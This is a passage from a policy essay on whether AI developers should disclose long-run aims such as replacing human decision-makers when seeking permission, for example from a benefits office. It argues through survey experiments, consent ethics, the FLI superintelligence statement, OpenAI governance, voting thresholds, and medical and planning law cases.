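| Date in 2024 | Participants | How headlines about existential risk changed ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability rose by 0.18 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact fell by 0.42 and likelihood rose by 0.36, both on a scale of 1 to 10, but neither change was significant after correction |
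| 13 June | 4,800 in the US | No significant change in capability, likelihood or impact after correction |

The fall in perceived impact in May is the only result in the table that points towards distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for some effects to appear by chance, so they corrected for multiple testing. After correction, the May result had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger June experiment, the estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11, and far from significant. In every June group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

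This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about a public hearing. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but a committee with only an hour has to take time from one subject to give it to the next. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The headlines were also about disasters, and no condition tested a company's account of a future it wants.

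Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaign messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. That is a reason for the committee to discuss error rates and staffing first. A one-page statement of the developer's plans would take perhaps five minutes of the hour, and the chair can stop a debate about digital minds from filling the rest.

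### Risks that nobody can refuse

The opposite objection concerns who bears the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family can say no, but Häggström argues that AI companies are taking a similar gamble with eight billion people and have asked almost none of them.

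Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages. Many people dispute this, but the problem of consent does not depend on a figure that high. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for AI's benefits, including protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. After 35 releases that is about 0.49, so extinction would be slightly more likely than survival even though each release met the limit.

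Disclosure alone would not have given anyone a way to refuse. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet capable of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that fully understanding such risks needed further research. It released the model anyway. Häggström compares this with the Manhattan Project physicists who checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called for further work, and the first test went ahead. OpenAI at least published its doubts, but readers who found the risk unacceptable could only object.

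In medicine, a patient who hears about a risk can decline the treatment. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why this does not carry over to large projects. If everyone affected had a veto, one person could stop almost anything. But when individuals are left "without the right to opt out", Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent fits such projects badly and asks for collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

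Defenders of ordinary politics can reply that democracies routinely impose risks on dissenters, such as when they build motorways and license chemical plants over the objections of people who live nearby. This is fair if the dissenters had a vote, if courts protect their basic rights, and if they can campaign to reverse the decision. The reply is convincing for the benefits agents. A legislature can authorise them without asking every claimant, provided it knows what it is authorising.

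A majority vote is a much less convincing justification for imposing the risks of superintelligence. A vote in the United States would impose the risk on people in Kenya who had no part in it. Outvoted citizens usually accept defeat partly because they may win next time, but there might be no later vote after a catastrophe. Häggström also complains that nobody has held the kind of election he describes, so developers cannot yet appeal to its result.

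The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of new technology as a social experiment, because people can learn some of its effects only by using it. On this view, the ethics of experiments should apply. Whoever introduces the technology should contain the risks, expand gradually, watch for harm and be able to stop, and a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Häggström notes that people kept finding new capabilities in frontier models for months after release, which provides some support for the comparison.

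This approach suits the benefits office. No one can predict how people will fare when agents sort their claims, and most claimants can't withdraw because they need the money. The department can compensate by running the pilot in one district, keeping a caseworker for anyone who asks, and setting an error rate at which it will stop. Telling claimants about the developer's long-run aims would not replace any of these protections. The conditions are harder to meet for superintelligence, since nobody knows how to contain or reverse the worst outcome.

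### People who cannot be asked

Future people cannot vote on what today's developers build, or on any other long-lasting decision, from nuclear waste to national debt. Societies usually respond by appointing guardians or by trying to leave their descendants a choice. Leaving a choice is more reliable, because a guardian has to guess what people a century from now will want. If a state keeps enough trained officials to take its decisions back from AI, the next generation can choose whether to keep delegating them.

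Nobody can ask a digital mind whether it wants to exist before creating it, just as nobody can ask a child. But a developer could also shape what a digital mind says once it exists. If the developer trained millions of copies to report that they enjoy processing claims, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had accepted anything. Giving them votes would not solve this, because whoever could copy them could also decide how many voters there are.

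Disclosure to an official cannot supply either group's consent. She can learn from it that the developer thinks her decision may affect them, but this is useful only if she has the authority to act on their behalf.

### "Strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, who ranged from the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained that "nobody developing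 these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK".

Public support is a separate condition from scientific agreement on safety, so even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would need it. This goes further than a duty to disclose, because the public could fully understand a developer's plans and still reject them.

But the statement doesn't define "strong", or say which public counts or who would measure its support. In the exchange Mowshowitz describes, Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible, and he feared what a body strong enough to prevent that would be like. Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a concern and work out plans later. Max Tegmark, FLI's president,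 said that campaigners rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

Tegmark's comparison justifies signing the statement, but a regulator could not use it to decide when to lift the prohibition. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the car, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few have, which is a strong argument against requiring public buy-in for every invention. The argument is weaker when developers themselves say that their product could end human control.

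A buy-in condition would also give companies a reason to spend heavily on persuasion. The remark Kokotajlo remembers about selling the public on AGI illustrates how they might do this. If a company won a vote with a campaign that described only cures for diseases, the result would not show that people had accepted handover. So those who want public buy-in also need disclosure, even though they think it is not enough.

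The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the conditions on superintelligence and adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life need "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". It also opposes development that irreversibly limits people's control over their future, a principle that would leave future generations with choices. The declaration's website lists supporters as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, though signatories commit themselves only to the spirit of the principles.

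The declaration tries to prevent the problem of digital minds. It opposes legal personhood for AI and says developers should not design systems that would deserve it. If developers complied, there would be no digital population whose consent anyone needed. But to comply, they would have to know which systems would deserve personhood, and scientists do not know this.

The declaration requires companies to be honest about their systems' capabilities and limitations but does not mention the companies' intentions. Its preamble warns that "an influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity, yet none of its principles would require a company supplying the benefits office to disclose whether it shares that aim. The declaration also does not specify whether a contract for sorting claims is part of a major transition. If each contract is too small to count, the transition could happen without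 any decision that required democratic support.

Citizens' assemblies could help decide such cases. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to question experts and campaigners, and ask them for recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its constitutional ban on abortion before the 2018 referendum. Members would be better informed about AI than most voters, and a developer could explain its plans to them at length.

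An assembly still depends on whoever sets its question. If a state asks members only how accurate the agents should be, they may never discuss whether agents should make decisions. The assembly's recommendations are also usually not binding, but officials who reject them should at least explain why. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* calls this deliberative accountability, and criticizes the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 for giving only very vague reasons.

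### What became of Altman's elected board

Altman's idea in 2016 was to have large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board, which went further than an assembly. His reason was that if he were not involved, he would wonder why the people in charge "get to decide what happens to me". At the time, he was reading James Madison's notes on the convention that drafted the US Constitution.

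In *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Louise Liebeskind doubts that such a process could work, because democratic deliberation is slow and works badly on problems people have not yet seen. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine in 1712, calling a summit of monarchs and peasants to decide how people should use it. They could hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution. She also asks what happens if many people do not want to live in the world Altman hopes for, which his plans for sharing out the wealth do not address.

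Her steam-engine example is less decisive for AI, because Newcomen did not publish predictions of an industrial revolution. AI company leaders do predict a transformation, so a summit today would have something to discuss, though it would have less if they did not disclose their expectations.

OpenAI did not create the elected board promised in 2016. In 2023 its charter required its six directors to represent the interests of "humanity", but the public had not chosen them. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists them as three of the company's co-founders, including Altman, and three independent members. Four of the six removed Altman that November. Microsoft and the company's staff then forced his return, which *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes as a sign that OpenAI may have drifted a long way from its early commitments.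 When OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, compared the announcement with the 2016 promise and asked what had happened to the wide swaths of the world mentioned in it.

OpenAI has tried smaller forms of participation. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Perrigo reports that the company gave researchers $1 million in 2023 to explore "democratic inputs" to AI and later set up a team to apply the results. Altman told him that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences".

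OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the best-documented attempt to consult the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with a model's reading of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

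OpenAI's collective alignment work is useful consultation. The company published the data and admitted that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy. But it also chose the prompts and decided which results to accept. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer a political question, but not whether OpenAI should build superintelligence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents collective alignment as one way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI.

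The OpenAI Foundation, a charity whose directors are still appointed, now controls the company. In 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a respected alignment researcher and government adviser, would join its board and its safety committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the company's restructuring and obtained commitments about its governance. These officials answer to two American states, which gives the public some control, though far less than Altman described.

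### How much agreement is enough

Anyone who wants collective consent has to decide how to count it. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose three reasons for withholding it from an option:

- **Sufficient support.** Too few people accept the option.
- **Minority protection.** Accepting it would impose a disproportionate cost on a united minority.
- **A decisively better alternative.** A clearly superior option is available. For example, everyone accepts another option and some people reject this one.

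In their model, each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. Any number of options can pass, including none. The simplest rule lets an option pass if the share of people who accept it is at least a threshold, α. Suppose 100 residents consider four policies for the benefits office:

| Policy | Residents who accept it | α = 1/3 | α = 1/2 | α = 2/3 | α = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
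| Agents sort claims and caseworkers decide | 85 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Agents decide routine claims | 60 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No agents | 40 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Agents decide all claims and appeals | 35 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The residents' opinions are the same in every column, but agents may decide routine claims if the town requires a simple majority and not if it requires two thirds. If it requires nine tenths, no policy passes, not even the status quo, so the town would also need a rule for that case. Dong and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the application, and it cannot be derived mathematically. "Strong public buy-in" also leaves the threshold open. FLI's own poll found 64% in favour of delaying superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which would meet a simple majority threshold but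 not a two-thirds one.

A threshold also doesn't account for who objects. Suppose the 40 residents who reject letting agents decide routine claims all depend on benefits. They agree that the worst policy is letting agents decide everything and the second worst is letting agents decide routine claims. Under a proportional rule, a group with 40% of the voters can block the options it ranks worst, up to 40% of the list. Each of the four policies is 25% of the list, so the group can block only the worst one, and agents may still decide routine claims.

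Dong and colleagues prefer a rule that divides the number of objectors by the number of people who accept the option. Here that is 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%, so the 40 objectors can block the two policies they like least. Agents may then sort claims but not decide them, even though 60 of the 100 residents would have let them decide. The rule gives small groups little extra power, since ten objectors facing 90 supporters could block 11% of the options instead of 10%.

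The third reason would apply if the 15 residents who reject sorting came to accept it. Everyone would then accept sorting, and the town should exclude the other three policies, since each has opponents.

Tests on real rankings suggest that a town would need more than one of these protections. In 50 of 319 cases where people judged AI-written answers to ethical questions, simple majority rule accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. In 52 of the 319, the proportional rule, used alone, accepted an answer that fewer than half the people approved of. However, the model assumes that people vote honestly, and someone still has to write the list of options and decide who may vote.

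It also assumes that voters know what each option involves. Suppose the 40 residents who depend on benefits accept sorting because they think caseworkers will keep making the decisions. The developer then reveals that it plans to end the sign-off in the second year, and 25 of them change their minds. Support for sorting falls from 85 to 60. The policy still passes by a simple majority, but under a two-thirds rule the developer would have won permission only because it hadn't disclosed its plan.

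## Whether a distant aim matters to a present decision: rules from medicine

The 25 residents who stopped supporting the benefits agents when they heard about the plan to end the sign-off clearly thought it mattered. The developer could answer that they were unreasonable, or that it cannot guess what every resident will care about. Courts have heard similar answers from doctors, who, like the developer, know much more than the people whose permission they need and have to choose what to tell them.

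### Who decides what matters

In the mid-twentieth century, American doctors seeking consent generally revealed only what another doctor would have revealed, a rule that Valley News calls the professional standard. Under this rule, doctors could justify withholding almost any information if enough of them withheld it. An AI developer could likewise leave its long-run aims out of an application as long as its competitors did the same.

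The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the professional standard in a case about a 19-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's case summary, *Canterbury v Spence*, records that his mother heard the operation was "not any more serious than any other operation". The surgeon removed part of a vertebra. The next day the patient fell out of bed and became paralysed. Nobody had warned him that the surgery might make such a fall more dangerous.

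The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) replaced the doctor's view of what to disclose with the patient's. *Professional Practice Standard of Disclosure* quotes the court's test, under which a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it when deciding. A surgeon knows better than a patient how often an operation causes paralysis, but has no special knowledge of how much risk of paralysis the patient would accept for relief from pain. LSU Law Center's *Reasonable-Person Standard* notes that the newer test is almost as ambiguous as the old one and that not every state accepts it.

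In Britain, the leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall, had diabetes, and was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, whose shoulders may be too wide to follow the head through the pelvis. Doctors call this shoulder dystocia. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention shoulder dystocia. The judgment gives these figures:

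| What could happen | How often |
|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia, when a diabetic woman gives birth vaginally | 9–10% |
| Heavy bleeding in the mother, if shoulder dystocia occurs | 11% |
| A very severe tear in the mother, if it occurs | 3.8% |
| Injury to the nerves of the baby's arm, if it occurs | About 0.2% |
| A trapped umbilical cord that causes cerebral palsy or death, if it occurs | Under 0.1% |

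The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. He had cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both.

The Scottish courts ruled for the health board, partly because the chance of a grave injury was so small. The UK Supreme Court thought they should have looked at the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency that happened in about one such birth in ten and whose treatment was frightening and sometimes damaging. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. It kept the reasonable-person test but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant.

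People arguing about AI often make the Scottish courts' mistake. A developer may say that rule by machines is too remote to mention to a benefits official, and it may be right. But the end of the sign-off would matter to her even if rule by machines never followed, just as shoulder dystocia mattered to Mrs Montgomery apart from the small risk of brain damage to her baby. The developer should therefore describe the stages between the present contract and its long-run aim, so that the official can judge each one separately.

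Small probabilities can also be material. The court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because it also depends on how a harm would affect the patient's life, the benefits she hopes for, and her alternatives. It cited an earlier case in which a doctor should have disclosed a 1–2% risk of a seriously bad result. *Hondroulis v. Schuhmacher*, an American case, mentions that a court held a doctor liable for not disclosing that one to three women in a thousand became pregnant after a sterilisation procedure. But these doctors had figures from earlier patients. Nobody has a comparable record of how often claims software leads to handover, so a developer can't be as precise when guessing about the next century.

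### Silence because people would refuse

McLellan said she did not mention shoulder dystocia because, if she did, "most women will actually say, 'I'd rather have a caesarean section'", and she did not think caesareans were in women's interests. Her preference also affected how she treated the baby's estimated weight. She would have offered a caesarean for a baby over 4 kilograms, but she estimated this one at 3.9, and it weighed 4.25 at birth. She knew that such estimates could be 10% out, but she ignored the margin because allowing for it would have meant operating on virtually all diabetic women.

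McLellan's explanation for not mentioning the risk helped Mrs Montgomery win. To receive damages, Mrs Montgomery had to show that the risk was material and that she would have chosen differently if she had known about it. The explanation supported both points, because McLellan had kept quiet when she expected the information to change women's decisions. Similarly, if a developer's manager told the sales team not to mention the second year because the department would never sign if it knew, that message would be excellent evidence that the second year matters to the department.

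This goes further than Luban's version of the publicity principle, because a patient needs no morally justifiable grounds for refusing. Lady Hale, one of the judges, said that McLellan's opinion of caesareans "does not look like a purely medical judgment" and that it looked like a belief that vaginal birth was morally better. A patient may weigh the two kinds of birth by her own values. A developer that thinks AI would run a benefits office better than people do is also partly making a value judgement, and its engineering skill gives it no authority to make that judgement for the state.

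People sometimes refuse because they have misunderstood. An official who hears that agents will decide claims alone may imagine far more mistakes than the agents would make. The court expected doctors to handle this by making sure that the patient knows the case for each option, then explaining which one they recommend and why. A developer can do the same, and may argue as hard as it likes for ending the sign-off, provided the official knows that it plans to end it.

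McLellan said she would have discussed the risk if Mrs Montgomery had asked about it specifically. Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about "exact risks". The lower courts thought that this general worry did not oblige McLellan to explain the risk. The UK Supreme Court considered worries relevant as well as questions, and held that McLellan should have raised the risk herself. By that standard, an official who says she is concerned about losing experienced staff has given the developer enough reason to tell her about the second year, even if she doesn't know the plan exists.

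The court did allow a doctor to withhold information under the therapeutic exception, if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. It insisted that the exception is narrow, and that doctors must not use it to prevent a choice they consider unwise. A doctor may also act without consent when a patient is unconscious and needs urgent treatment.

Neither exception helps a developer much. A statement about long-run aims may alarm or anger an official, but that isn't damage to her health, and fear that she will react badly is close to the reason the court rejected. The emergency exception requires both urgency and a patient who is unable to decide. Some developers say that competition leaves no time for long deliberation, but an official in a hurry can still decide.

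The court's remarks on clarity give more support to staged communication. A doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. Patients may also decline to hear about the risks. The judgment thus favours a short conversation about what matters over complete disclosure, though the patient's view determines what matters.

### When the doctor has another purpose

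*Montgomery* concerns the risks of a treatment and its alternatives, so it would not have required McLellan to describe her hopes for the future of obstetrics. The closest precedent for a duty to disclose a purpose is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). There had been no trial, so the court assumed the patient's allegations were true.

John Moore had leukaemia. In October 1976, his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore agreed. Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research, and gave written instructions for this in the two days before the operation on 20 October. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle several times to give blood and other samples, which Golde told him were necessary for his health. Golde developed a line of cells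 from Moore's blood, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

The court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose personal interests, in research or money, that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's medical judgement. A doctor who wants samples for research may recommend a procedure that helps the research more than the patient. Removing Moore's spleen did help him, but the court said this did not excuse Golde's failure to disclose his interests.

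Moore's claim depended on when Golde formed his plan. Moore had no claim over the blood tests on 5 October, because he did not allege that Golde had already decided to exploit his cells, but he did have one over the operation fifteen days later. This supports the view that adopted goals need disclosure more than private hopes do. The court also exempted interests that play an insignificant part in a doctor's recommendation. It cared whether an interest might influence the doctor's advice, and even an aim twenty years away can do that.

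Suppose the developer recommends that caseworkers write down their reasons whenever they overrule the agents. These records would help the department find errors, and would also give the developer material for training agents to decide claims without caseworkers. If the developer already intends to use the records this way, the official has the same reason to want to know as Moore did, because the advice may serve a purpose other than hers. She might still agree, but ask who will own the records.

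The court acknowledged an argument for Golde's side, that telling patients about research and financial interests might distract them from their health. This resembles the AI Now Institute's worry about grand promises. The court still required disclosure, because patients have the right to decide where their interests lie. It added that a doctor with a research interest cannot stay silent on the ground that the patient might object to taking part.

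In *The limits of disclosure* (2006), most research participants wanted to know about investigators' financial interests, but very few said that the information would affect their decision, and many assumed that institutions were managing any conflicts. The information can still be material, since people may consider a fact important and go ahead anyway. But the findings suggest that disclosure alone would seldom stop a project, and that some people rely on an institution to have checked already. Residents may likewise assume that their benefits department has checked.

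Boozang, Coleman and Greenwood, in *An Argument Against Embedding Conflicts of Interest Disclosures in Informed Consent*, accept that respect for patients requires researchers to disclose conflicts of interest. But they object to putting the disclosure in consent forms, which already overload people with information, and they consider transparency an inadequate way to manage serious conflicts. This suggests that a developer should state its long-run aims separately and give the department time to examine them before anyone signs. If those aims conflict seriously with the department's interests, the department also needs an independent adviser.

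*Moore* is weaker support for developers' duties than it first appears. *Modernizing Informed Consent* finds no consensus on whether doctors must disclose facts beyond the traditional medical ones, though it argues that they should when the facts are within their expertise and a reasonable patient would find them material. In *Moore*, only Golde had a direct duty to disclose, because the university, another researcher and two companies were not Moore's doctors.

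In dissent, Justice Stanley Mosk called the remedy "largely illusory". To win damages, a patient must prove that a reasonable person who knew about the research would have refused the treatment, and hardly anyone with Moore's illness would have. A state would face the same difficulty if it bought accurate software at half price and later complained that the supplier had hidden its plans. Mosk also pointed out that a right to refuse did not give Moore a share of the profits. An official may likewise care more about getting better terms than about refusing the agents.

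### Why ethics boards ignore long-range effects

The strongest medical precedent against disclosure comes from research ethics. Much research on people in the United States falls under the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations that requires an ethics board to approve each covered study. The board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as possible effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

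Suppose researchers want to test whether claimants fill in forms faster with an AI agent's help. If the test succeeds, a legislature might close local benefits offices. A member of the study's review board who thinks that would be a disaster should not count it as a risk of the study. By analogy, an official reviewing claims software should ignore the technology's possible long-run effects on government.

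The regulation does not explain the exclusion, but there are good reasons for it. Ethics boards exist to protect the people being studied. The US health department's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that the regulations contain little that explicitly addresses harm to anyone else. Long-range effects are also hard to predict, and a board that tried could block research because its members disliked the policies the findings might support. Other people decide later how to apply the findings, and in a democracy they answer to voters.

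These reasons also apply to some of what a developer might disclose. Other states might copy the pilot, or a future government might use its results to cut staff, but those governments will make their own decisions. The official would overstep her role if she refused the software because of what they might do. The exclusion is also a useful warning against asking a county benefits office to judge the future of humanity.

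They carry over much less well when the developer itself intends the effects. A researcher publishes a finding and other people decide what to do with it, but the developer would run the pilot, study the results and then extend the agents' use. Its intention makes the later steps less speculative, though they may still fail. The official also can't assume that somebody else will review those steps. She may be the person who is supposed to decide whether machines take over the department's decisions, and this contract may be her best opportunity to do so. The concern for free inquiry is also weaker for a company selling a service than for a scientist asking a question.

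The exclusion also applies only to how boards weigh risks. The Common Rule still requires researchers to tell participants the purposes of a study and give them the information a reasonable person would want. When appropriate, researchers must also say that they may use participants' samples for profit, and whether participants will share in it. So if one purpose of a study is to produce a distant effect, the board may have to disregard that effect even though participants are entitled to hear about it. The exclusion therefore supports limiting what a regulator may hold against a developer more than it supports letting the developer withhold its long-run goals from the public.

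Officials should avoid copying an imbalance in the rule. A board may count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, but it may not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge against the study. A developer would have the same advantage if it could promise a transformed public service in its application while treating the loss of human control as too speculative to discuss. Officials should be free to ask about long-run harms when an application relies on long-run benefits.

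### Consent for one use and then another

Researchers often keep blood or tissue for studies that nobody has yet designed, so they cannot describe each study's purpose in advance. The Common Rule lets them ask for broad consent. They must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them. They must also say what kinds of institution might do the research and how long it may continue, which can be indefinitely. If they do not plan to give people details of each study, they must say so, and must tell people that they "might have chosen not to consent" to some of the studies.

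A developer with uncertain plans could similarly state that it expects to extend the agents to other decisions, that it doesn't yet know which ones, and that the department might have refused some of them. This would answer the objection that nobody can disclose a plan that doesn't exist yet. The official could then accept the uncertainty, limit the extensions to certain kinds of decision, or insist on approving each one.

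Broad consent, however, is a much weaker protection than it sounds. Researchers can often reuse samples without it once they have removed the details that identify the donor, although they must warn people of this possibility when collecting new samples for a study. A person who agrees to almost any future use also has little control over how their samples are used. A developer could honestly write "any decision the department makes" in its application, but an official who accepted that wording would give up most of her power to refuse.

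In the Havasupai case, researchers and the people they studied disagreed about what a consent covered. The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. According to allegations reported in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009), the researchers met the Tribal Council several times and mentioned only diabetes research. English was not the members' first language, and many did not speak it.

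The researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, subjects that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. A student's thesis used the DNA to argue that the tribe's ancestors had come from Asia. According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, this contradicted the tribe's teaching that it originated in the canyon, and the tribe based its sovereignty and its claim to be the canyon's guardian on that teaching.

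None of this made giving blood more dangerous, so a reviewer who looked only at the physical risks to donors would have found the diabetes study and the migration study almost identical. The donors objected to the questions the researchers had used their blood to answer, and some of the findings threatened the standing of the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood. The second part of the *Montgomery* test fits this case well. An average American might not mind a study of ancient migration, but researchers who worked with the tribe could have found out that its members would.

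The facts remained in dispute. Harmon reported in *The New York Times* that the geneticist responsible said she had permission for wider genetic studies. The Court of Appeals of Arizona's *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) concerned whether the plaintiffs had followed the state's rules for notifying public bodies of a claim, and did not depend on whether their consent covered the later studies. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the blood. The case is therefore better evidence of how people react to an unexpected use than of what the law requires.

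It also points to a duty missing from *Moore*. Golde already had his plan when he asked for consent, so he should have disclosed it then. Researchers who think of a new use years later had nothing to disclose at the start, but they should go back and ask if the original consent doesn't cover it. A developer that starts with a modest aim and adopts a larger one in the third year should do the same. The university could at least return the blood, but a developer that asks too late can't bring back the department's experienced caseworkers.

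### Where the analogy fails

A doctor can ask one patient what she cares about and adjust the conversation to suit her, but an official decides for thousands of claimants, who disagree about what they would want to know. Mrs Montgomery could also have chosen not to hear about the risks, since she and her baby would live with the result. The official is not free to remain ignorant, because other people will bear most of the consequences of her decision.

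The Common Rule treats public programmes differently from medical treatment. It exempts some federal studies of benefit programmes from its usual requirements, including studies of new claims procedures, but the department responsible must list each study on a public website before it begins. For similar state or local projects that the rule covers, an ethics board may waive individual consent if the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. A government can therefore sometimes test a new claims system without asking every claimant for consent, which gives the officials who authorise the test more responsibility to find out about the developer's plans.

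The relationship also differs. A patient relies on a doctor to advise her in her interest, and the law imposes duties on the doctor for that reason. A supplier is usually expected to look after its own interests, and nobody would require it to describe its competitors' products as a doctor must describe alternative treatments. Some commercial dealings, such as public share sales, carry duties to disclose material facts, but they have their own rules. The medical cases apply most closely when the supplier also acts as an adviser. If the developer tells the department how many caseworkers it needs, or when it can safely end the sign-off, the department is relying on the developer's judgement much as Moore relied on Golde's.

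Finally, medical consent assumes that people can decline. Mrs Montgomery would have received a caesarean if she had asked for one, and research participants can leave a study without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Claimants who need the money have no such choice, and the official may be able to decline only until her experienced caseworkers have left.

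## When a first step must be judged with what follows: rules from infrastructure and field trials

A developer can try to answer the worry about vanishing caseworkers by promising to seek permission in stages. It asks now to let its agents sort claims, and promises to ask again before they decide any claims and before they work on the budget. The official can then examine a working product when she judges each release. People who build roads, laboratories and oil wells have long made similar offers, and planning law has developed rules for when to accept them.

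Splitting a project benefits the builder because many planning rules apply only above a certain size. Suppose a state requires a full assessment of any road that destroys more than 50 acres of wetland. A builder whose road would destroy 120 acres can apply for three sections that destroy 40 acres each. None of them needs a full assessment, so nobody assesses the total damage. Applying for the sections one at a time also helps the builder, because once two are built and the road ends in a field, refusing the third looks wasteful.

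Environmental law therefore often makes officials consider connected parts of a project together. How far ahead they must look is less clear, because almost any road might lead to the building of another.

### The half-empty building

The best-known American answer comes from the Supreme Court of California in *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988). In February 1985 the Regents, who govern the university, bought an office building in a partly residential neighbourhood of San Francisco. The university could use only about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet. The state transport department leased half the building until 1990 and could extend the lease to 1995.

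The university decided to move pharmacy laboratories into its part. The laboratories handled toxic chemicals, carcinogens and radioactive substances, and the neighbours objected. California law required an environmental impact report, which the university wrote itself. The report covered the laboratories that would move first and did not assess the effects of using the other 254,000 square feet. The Regents argued that they had not formally approved any use for that space, so there was nothing to assess.

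The court unanimously disagreed. It held that a report must analyse future expansion or other action if two things are true:

1. The later action is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project.
2. It will probably change the scope or nature of the initial project, or its environmental effects.

The university's own documents were enough to meet the first part. The university estimated in its report that 460 people would work in the building at first, and 860 once the whole building was available. In a letter of November 1985, the chancellor had promised at least 80% of the building to departments mainly doing biomedical research. The Regents replied that only they could approve plans, regardless of what a chancellor or dean wrote. The court declined to examine the university's internal procedures, because "it is the substance of the evidence, not the source alone, that matters".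 The second part was easily met, since the university would occupy three and a half times the space with nearly twice the people.

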